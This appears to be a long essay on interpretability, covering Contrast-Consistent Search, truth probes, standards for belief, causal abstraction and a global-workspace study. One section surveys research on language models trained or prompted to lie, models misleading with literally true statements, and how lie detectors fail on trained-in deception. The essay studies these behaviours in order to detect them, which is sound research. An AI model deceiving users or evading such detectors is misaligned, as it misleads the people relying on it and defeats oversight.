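Anyone can check whether a word begins with S, or which name occurs only once in a sentence, so researchers can label as many examples as they need. Truth is harder, because nobody can label many of the statements we would most like a model's help with. But we know some general constraints on truth, such as that a statement and its negation are never both true. One could therefore search a model for whatever satisfies such constraints, which amounts to a network specification of truth.

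In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to specify truth through constraints. They were concerned that models which imitate human text will repeat human mistakes, and that models trained on human ratings may learn to write falsehoods the raters can't detect. They thought such a model might still represent the truth internally, since truth is useful for so many tasks, and they expected few of the model's other features to have the same logical structure as truth.

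### Contrast-Consistent Search

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions without answers.

1. Write out each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise, the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
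4. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true.

Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

> loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe trained on this term alone could assign 0.5 to every text. The confidence term prevents this because it is small only if at least one of the two texts gets a low probability.

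| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. A probe that calls every truth false and every falsehood true therefore has the same loss as a perfect one, just as exchanging "acidic" and "alkaline" left the acid network true. When Burns and colleagues scored a probe, they used whichever of the two labellings was more accurate. They note that conjunctions could show which labelling is correct without labelled examples. If one of A and B is true and the other is false, then "A and B" is false, so the group that the probe puts the conjunction in must be the false one.

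They tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, identifying the topic of a text and answering common-sense questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This average omits one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

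Burns and colleagues also put some wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, to encourage the models to answer wrongly. This lowered the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the CCS probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found information in the model that its answers did not reflect. However, the evidence comes from a single model, because the misleading questions had little effect on most of the others.

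### Everything else that meets the constraints

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has a great many rivals. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h:

> Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0
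>
> Confidence: one of h and 1 − h is 0, so the smaller of them, squared, is 0

The loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is h. The proof requires only that the value of h flips between the two texts. With ten questions there are 2^10 = 1,024 such rules, and only one answers all ten correctly.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for values in between. Take any probe and any set of questions, and replace p by 1 − p in both texts of those questions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss stays the same. By flipping the right questions, we can turn any probe into a probe for any other property at no cost. (This is exact only for a corrected loss. The original one favours probabilities near 0 over those near 1, so flipping 0.8 and 0.3 would reduce it from 0.10 to 0.05.)

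All of these rules satisfy the constraints, so CCS leaves "true" underdetermined, as we would expect from the Newman and Putnam objection.

The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or even that such a probe can be linear. The number of letters in a question probably isn't a direction in any model's activations. The restriction to linear probes serves the same purpose as Lewis's restriction to natural properties, which is to exclude gerrymandered candidates. It is enough to pick out truth only if truth is the only property that has opposite values in the two texts and corresponds to a direction in the activations.

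### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A small example shows what happens if there is another. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers after we subtract the averages. The first is 1 if the answer in the text is right and −1 if it is wrong. The second is 3 if the answer matches the opinion the text gives for a character called Alice, and −3 if it doesn't.

| Direction | Scores for the two texts | Probabilities | Loss |
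|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the right answer | 1 and −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.072 |
| (0, 1), Alice's answer | 3 and −3 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.002 |

Making the first direction ten times as long would also bring its loss almost to zero, so both properties can meet the constraints. But a probe that starts from a random direction will tend to end up with Alice's answer, because the activations vary more along the direction for that answer.

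Farquhar and colleagues built such cases for three models, the largest being DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They trained 50 probes from different random starts. For comparison, they used two standard techniques that do not use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into groups.

In one experiment they added the word "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of both texts about a film review. All three methods classified the reviews well until these words were added. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to chance for Chinchilla, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. A probe has to give the two texts opposite answers, and it can do this even though the added word is the same in both, because it can respond to the combination of that word and the sentiment.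 It can put "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" on one side, and the other two combinations on the other.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

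In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answer she would give for texts about companies and the right answer for other texts. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer for both, and the model trained to follow instructions remained accurate.

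Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what the probes found in the second experiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the two sentiment labels in the text, each "positive" or "negative", match. That explanation doesn't fit the third experiment, where Alice has not yet answered.

Ordinary choices of wording also affected the probes, so the problem is not limited to data with planted words such as "banana". On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the probes did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal, careful answers. Without labels, we would have no principled way to choose between the prompts. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict, although PCA makes no use of consistency. The consistency constraint, which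 was supposed to pick out truth, therefore seems to contribute little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their wording, and then finding the next most prominent, which need not be knowledge.

Burns has suggested that only a few features of a model will resemble truth closely enough to cause confusion, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

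### Truth probes and the word "not"

Labels would rule out Alice, at least when she is sometimes wrong. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that labelled examples had problems of their own. They used true and false statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected about animals, companies, scientific facts and other subjects. For each subject, they trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, with statements about the other subjects. Then they added "not" to the test statements. These are the results for the last layer:

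| Test statements | As written | Negated | Negated, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

For the last column, the training data included both the test statements in their original form and negated statements about the other subject. The probes still did little better than guessing. They weren't simply ignoring the word "not", since that would make them right on only about 17% of the negated facts.

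A probe can fall below chance like this if a second property matches truth in ordinary statements and is its opposite in negated ones. Here are four invented activations:

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, true | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary, false | (−1, −1) | −1 | −3 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

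Both directions classify the ordinary statements perfectly, but (1, 2) gets every negated statement wrong, which labelled negations would reveal. *Truth is Universal* addresses the failure on negations with a classifier that reportedly distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. So better training data can probably eliminate this rival to truth.

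Other rivals are harder to rule out. To train a probe on labels, we need statements whose truth value nobody disputes. Among these, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to confirm online, that appear in textbooks and that scientists accept. Statements such as "we are morally responsible for our choices" could separate some of these properties from truth, but we don't know how to label them. Levinstein and Herrmann add that if some labels are wrong, a probe for "commonly believed" may score higher than a probe for truth.

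They also tried CCS on simple statements and their negations. The loss was very low, but the accuracy was only 50–57%. Accuracy can't fall below 50% because it is calculated using the better of the two labellings. At two of the three layers they examined, the probes had mostly learned which statements contained a negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide this.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence can't isolate truth, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1. But this identity doesn't show that a probe for "true and P" would be coherent, because a probe has to score a statement and its negation by the same rule. Under the rule "true and commonly believed", "The naked eye can see the Great Wall from the Moon" gets 0 because it is false, and its negation gets 0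 because few people believe it. The probabilities add up to 0, and the loss is 1. The rule "most people believe it" supports their claim better. It gives the false statement 1 and its true negation 0, so the loss is zero although both answers are wrong.

### Four standards for belief

If a few constraints have too many realisations, the natural response is to add more constraints. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the same researchers as the tests on negation, does this by defining a belief-like representation in terms of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a different degree, and the paper argues that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to speak of belief.

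| Standard | Measurement | A rival that could pass this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score statements that have settled answers and that the model should know | "scientists accept it" |
| Coherence | Compare a statement's score with those of its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other statements | "most people believe it" |
| Uniformity | Build the probe on one subject, such as cities, and test it on others, such as plants | "true and easy to check online" |
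| Use | Shift the activation towards "false" and see whether the model does worse at tasks that depend on the statement | "the next word will be 'True'", if the task is to judge statements |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, before we can make sense of anything else they say. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, but reasonableness is hard to test, and true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

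Coherence has the advantage that it doesn't require known answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that gives "the number is even" a probability of 0.7 should give its negation 0.3. The standard also covers combinations of sentences, so a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also measure belief in the two joined by "and".

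The uniformity constraint is partly for our convenience. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, it would still have beliefs in a sense, but we couldn't use a probe built on known facts to learn what it believes about anything else. There is already some evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth can differ even between statements about cities and their negations.

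Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test for use with an imagined model that must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for someone going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief. Such predictions are generally difficult because they depend on what the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, but the two will write different things.

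Together, the four standards exclude much more than CCS does, but they may not exclude popular opinion. Representing and using what most people believe, on any subject, helps a model predict human text. Popular opinion is also nearly coherent, and it is accurate on the well-known facts that make up most test sets. Testing misconceptions, such as the one about the Great Wall, would distinguish popular opinion from truth, but not from a false belief held by the model. To distinguish those two, we could ask the model to describe what an astronaut on the Moon can see and check whether its descriptions follow the score even when we don't ask about the statement itself.

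The standard of use also looks too loose compared with Yetman's account of representation, which requires the information to support robust behaviour concerning the thing represented. In one experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein cite, Marks and Tegmark altered a truth direction and checked whether the model still correctly labelled statements "true" or "false". A drop in accuracy shows that the direction affects which of the two words the model writes. But the direction might have no effect on other behaviour, such as recommending an umbrella, and in that case calling it a "belief" would overstate its role.

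### Beliefs, goals and thought logs

A belief is what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a stance towards a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. One can believe that it will rain, hope that it will or intend to make it rain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers have to identify these attitudes and not just concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents that a war has begun, we need to know whether it believes this or wants it.

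He proposes thought logging as a long-term goal, which no method comes close to yet. A second system would read the model's activations and list the model's attitudes as they occur. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers takes the problem from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined having to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. We have nearly all the relevant facts about a neural network, but belief and desire constrain each other. On one principle Chalmers discusses, a system desires something, roughly, when its actions would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Suppose a model tells a user that a bridge is safe. It may believe the bridge is safe and want to inform the user, or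 believe the bridge is unsafe and want to deceive the user. Both pairs fit what it wrote, so this principle alone has at least two realisations.

Philosophical theories of content usually rely on information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it leads to). Chalmers reports a common view that neither is enough. He finds the same division in interpretability, where probes measure information and interventions test use. In one experiment on use, Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the new "belief" does well on use and badly on coherence.

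Probes have further limits as a way to produce a thought log. Someone must choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true, which is easy for a board game and hard for most other subjects. Feng and colleagues reduced the need to choose each proposition in advance by training separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name goes with which country. They could then combine the probes' outputs into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". No comparable method exists for goals, since we have no independent record of a model's goals to train on.

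Chalmers also distinguishes active beliefs from lasting ones, which a person holds even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's active beliefs would be in its activations and its lasting beliefs in its weights. A truth probe reads activations, so it applies only to statements that someone has given to the model. If we specify belief by a reduction sentence that begins "if someone runs the model on the statement", we leave nearly all of the model's lasting beliefs undetermined.

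Some people object that a model can't have beliefs because it has no mind. Chalmers suggests avoiding this dispute by speaking of generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents one temperature and has another as its goal. The proposal is practical, but it greatly weakens the claim that a model "believes" something. For example, a thermostat's representation would fail the standard of coherence because a thermostat can't combine propositions.

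### Lie detectors in 2026

Most recent work concerns lying, which adds a further condition, because a liar has to say something false while believing otherwise. Researchers therefore need a label for lies as well as for truth. A case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. This definition requires no theory of belief and excludes honest mistakes. As an explicit definition, it implies that a model which deceives on its own initiative never lies. It would be safer as a reduction sentence that applies only when someone has instructed the model to deceive. The study also tests its probes on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, to see whether they detect lying in general.

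The question that Alice raised also arises in a larger study. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses that people then checked. Many of the eight existing probes they tested on these responses failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same character. That comparison is fairer because a probe can't succeed merely by detecting that the model is playing a part. The probes may have failed because they track the character's beliefs, or because the model represents the actual truth less clearly while it is in character.

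In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to verify models' beliefs before testing lie detectors on them. He trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and confirmed the hidden beliefs from the reasoning they wrote out before answering. The beliefs also carried over to tasks outside the training. Cooney compared four lie detectors: two probes on activations, one detector that used the probabilities the model gives to words, and a judge that reads the written reasoning. On 31 ordinary models that were prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, every detector except the judge did much worse.

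The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. Cooney warns that this score is partly an artefact, because the check on hidden beliefs favoured beliefs that show up in the written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

If we let uniformity cover kinds of lying as well as subjects, these results compare with the four standards as follows:

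| Work | What the results test | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| von Klinski and colleagues | Accuracy when a character's beliefs differ from the truth; uniformity between ordinary and role-played answers | Coherence and use |
| Cooney | Accuracy when the model's belief is known; uniformity between prompted and trained-in lies | Coherence, and whether the model uses what the probes read |

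A detector's score can't show whether the model uses what the detector finds. Showing that requires an intervention, like the one by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu on the neurons behind a model's judgments of statements. Their result is good evidence of use, but only when the model judges statements. It doesn't show whether the same neurons matter when the model lies or gives advice.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models do this reliably. Suppose a buyer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the seller truthfully replies that it passed its inspection last month. The probe would correctly score the reply as true, but the buyer may wrongly conclude that the car has never been in an accident.

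## Steps of a calculation: parts identified by causal role

Nobody has a complete theory of how beliefs, goals and actions fit together, so a network specification of belief has to rely on a few loose constraints. A calculation is easier to specify because we can write down the whole theory as an algorithm. If a neural network adds three numbers, it might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both orders give the same answer but have different intermediate sums, and we can ask which sum the neural network computes.

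*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory for answering such questions. We treat the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and assign each variable to a part of the network. Then we change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output.

### Swapping a partial sum

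The usual change is an interchange intervention. We run the algorithm on one input, the base, but give one variable the value it has for another input, the source. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the two ways of adding make different predictions:

| Variable | Value for the source | Rest of the calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plus second | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 | 12 |
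| Second plus third | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 12 | 13 |

The base input gives 6 and the source input gives 16. Suppose we copy part of the network's activation from the source run into the base run. If the output becomes 12, that part behaves like "first plus second". If the output stays at 6, the part makes no difference. If it becomes 16, the part carries everything that determines the answer.

Some pairs of inputs cannot distinguish the algorithms. For example, both predict 12 when the source is (4, 5, 6). The theory does not specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so researchers have to choose them.

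Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tested swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the output matches the prediction after 90 of 100 swaps, the accuracy is 90%. When a task has only two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%.

### Finding the part

The part that corresponds to a variable need not be a neuron. Take a toy network that turns its input (a, b, c) into two numbers:

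> ((a + b)/3 + c, (a + b)/3 − c)

Its output is twice the first number plus the second, which is a + b + c. The activation is (4, −2) for the base and (10, −4) for the source. These are the results of swapping different parts:

| Swapped part | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, −2) | 6 |
| First number | (10, −2) | 18 |
| Second number | (4, −4) | 4 |
| Score along (1, 1) | (6, 0) | 12 |

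Neither neuron behaves like "first plus second", but the direction (1, 1) does, because the score along it depends only on a + b.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, finds such directions by training:

1. Write down an algorithm and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
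2. Start with a random rotation of activation space, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons.
3. Swap a variable's coordinates between two runs, rotate back, and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Adjust the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, and repeat with other pairs of inputs. The network itself does not change.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

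A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"). They could break down the representation of entailment into representations of the individual words, but could not do this for equality. A perfect score for the variable "entails" therefore did not mean that the network had reduced the two words to a yes or a no.

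### A specification made of swaps

An algorithm with its predictions about swaps is a network specification. In the toy network, let V be the part for "first plus second" and C the part for the third number:

> If V comes from one run and C from a second, the output is the sum of the first run's first two numbers and the second run's third number.

With V from (4, 5, 7) and C from (2, 2, 10), the output should be 9 + 10 = 19. V and C are defined only by how they combine to give the output, much as force is defined by how Newton's laws relate it to mass. A realisation is an assignment of parts of the network to V and C that makes the prediction correct for every pair of runs. The interchange intervention accuracy measures how close an assignment comes to this on the pairs tested.

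The specification leaves open how V encodes the sum. A network could store −9 instead of 9 and subtract it later without changing the result of any swap. A swap copies a part's contents without decoding them, so it can show that the contents for (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) are interchangeable, but not whether they encode 9 or −9. This ambiguity is usually harmless, because both descriptions identify the same step in the calculation.

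It matters more if algorithms with different steps fit the same network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this can happen, and that one algorithm can also fit several different parts of a network.

### A map for every algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. It allows any invertible map from activations to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five assumptions:

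1. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

We can follow the argument with a network that adds three whole numbers and the algorithm that starts with "second plus third":

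1. Choose new coordinates so that each one, by itself, identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Let the first coordinate stand for "second plus third".
2. Swap this coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 7) into the run on (1, 2, 3). It now identifies one input while the remaining coordinates identify the other, which never happens in an ordinary run.
3. Since no ordinary run uses this combination, we can decide which activation it stands for. The algorithm predicts 13, so choose an activation that makes the network output 13.
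4. Do the same for every other combination. Each output has infinitely many activations that lead to it, so no two combinations need to share one, and the map remains invertible.

The map is then a list of the right answers for every pair of inputs, and the network contributes little beyond its ability to output 13.

The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is essential. In the toy network, (4, 5, 7) and (5, 4, 7) both produce (10, −4). The algorithm that starts with "second plus third" predicts 13 after a swap from (4, 5, 7) and 12 after a swap from (5, 4, 7). No map can produce both results from the same activation, so this algorithm does not fit the toy network. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly give different inputs different activations.

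The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the name task, in which one person gives something to another. Their algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or second of the two names, then outputs the other name. For the map, they trained a separate neural network whose calculation can be run backwards.

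The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. But with the most complex map, the algorithm fitted this model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when its weights were still random. It also fitted the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. However, the score counts runs with a swap, where the map can produce the correct answer even if the network can't. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

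Training did not always find a map. Sutter and colleagues also studied a small network that compares vectors, and tried to fit an algorithm that starts by copying the first vector. Even the non-linear map stayed near 50% accuracy on the usual training data, though it reached over 99% when it had only 1,000 training examples to fit.

### Which maps to allow

If unrestricted maps make the test trivial, we can allow only linear ones. We then need a reason for choosing that restriction, just as we do for Lewis's restriction to natural properties.

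One possible reason to allow only linear maps is that models encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues reply that networks calculate non-linear functions, so nothing guarantees this. They cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. These aren't clear counterexamples, because a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains a circle. However, if we restrict the maps because we believe in linear encoding, we can't then treat a good fit as evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear maps because the fit of these maps follows the model's performance. They admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can supply part of the answer.

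A better reason to limit complexity might come from the rest of the network. The next layer can read a direction by multiplying and adding, but it might need many steps to undo a complicated map. Harding restricts probes on similar grounds. This would justify a limit that depends on the network instead of on our preferences, though the limit need not exclude every nonlinear map.

We can also leave the maps unrestricted and test them on new inputs. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When they used different names for testing, they could no longer fit the algorithm to the random version of the largest model. In the trained version, the complex map still fitted perfectly and the linear map fitted reasonably well.

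This reply seems more convincing. The algorithm describes one procedure for all names, so a map that works only for familiar names does not realise it. A list of answers for known pairs of inputs could pass a test on new names only by luck. But two algorithms with different steps might both pass the test on the same trained network, and we would still need another reason to choose between them.

### Whether an explanation can fit a model

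Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. On their view, a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the representations the network has learned and the calculations it performs on them. They call the idealised version the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. In practice, the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer should closely match the network's activations over some range of inputs.

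This requires more than correct outputs. Both ways of adding three numbers give the right sum, but only one has an intermediate step that corresponds to anything in the toy network. The requirement also differs from faithfulness as researchers measure it with interchange intervention accuracy, which compares only outputs after swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this measure.

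However, the algorithm's intermediate value for (4, 5, 7) is 9, while the toy network's activation is (10, −4). We need a translation between them to say whether they match, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers the case where any translation is allowed. We could instead require an explanation to predict the activations themselves, but the most faithful explanation would then be an exact copy of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not regard a copy as a good explanation, because they think explanations must compress what they explain. We would then have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation. Sutter and colleagues face a similar choice between a translation's accuracy and its complexity, and they have no principled way to make it.

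This objection does not rule out a weaker version of the claim. The theorem concerns which algorithms we can fit to a network, so there may still be a fact about which steps the network goes through. In the toy network, we can see from the formula that the first two numbers enter only through their sum. Large models also have formulas, but they are far too long for anyone to read the steps from them.

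### The global workspace

A causal role can also come from cognitive science. According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialised processes work largely separately, and people can report and reason with something when it enters a workspace that many of these processes can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations with a similar role in Anthropic's Claude models. They required five properties: the model can report these representations, bring them up when told to, reason with them and use each of them in many operations, but does not need them for routine processing.

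To find candidates, they calculated how a small change in an activation would affect the model's chance of producing a given token, now or later in the text. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts gave one direction per token at each layer. They call the activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. Because this method selects directions for their effect on what the model writes, success on the first property is partly built in, and the other four are more informative. These are examples of the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

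| Property | Example | Result over many trials |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport. Replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the activation makes it name rugby. | The new item was among the five likeliest answers in 88% of trials. |
| Control | The model copies a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. "Orange" becomes the strongest direction. | Target concepts appeared often with an instruction and almost never without one. |
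| Reasoning | The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. | The answer changed as predicted for 70% of 50 questions. |
| Many uses | Replacing "France" with "China" changes the answers about its capital, language and continent. | 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 did at double strength. |
| Selectivity | After a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changes the author the model names, but it still continues the passage in Spanish. | Eight passages showed the same pattern. |

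The spider test is close to an interchange intervention on the algorithm "identify the animal, then recall how many legs it has". But Gurnee and colleagues did not train the directions to make such swaps succeed, so the map could not have learned the right answers that way, which was possible in the experiment on random models. The directions can also reveal several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top-ranked direction was first the one for 21, then the one for 42, and only in the final layers the one for 49.

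To test whether other directions would have worked equally well, Gurnee and colleagues also built concept representations by a different method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. For the unspoken step in a two-step question, the J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space values fixed, much as one holds backup heads fixed to measure a single head's contribution.

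They also removed the ten strongest directions at each position. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

These results are good evidence that one small set of representations plays several roles that different parts of the model could have played. They don't show that the J-space is the only such set, or that it is complete. The method finds only concepts that a single token can name, and Gurnee and colleagues call their limit on the number of directions somewhat arbitrary. Swaps of number words often failed, which could mean that the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or that the method found the wrong directions for them.

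The test of selectivity also depends on what counts as routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a language model's automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space. By that definition, the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space can't be false. We can test the claim only if we decide beforehand which tasks are automatic, for example by asking which tasks people do without deliberate attention.

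Whether the J-space is a global workspace depends on which parts of global workspace theory define the term. The theory also describes separate processors that compete to enter the workspace, and loops that send its contents back to them. Language models have no obvious counterpart to these processors, and within a single pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The neuronal version of the theory predicts that the brain commits suddenly to one interpretation of an ambiguous input. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two country names, activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other. Gurnee and colleagues think it is unclear whether this matches what happens in the brain. They claim that the J-space has many of the workspace's functional properties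 but only some of its architectural ones.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed that version, comment on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The word "conscious" in their title could refer to the ability to report and use information, or to subjective experience. The five properties concern only that ability, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how it relates to subjective experience.
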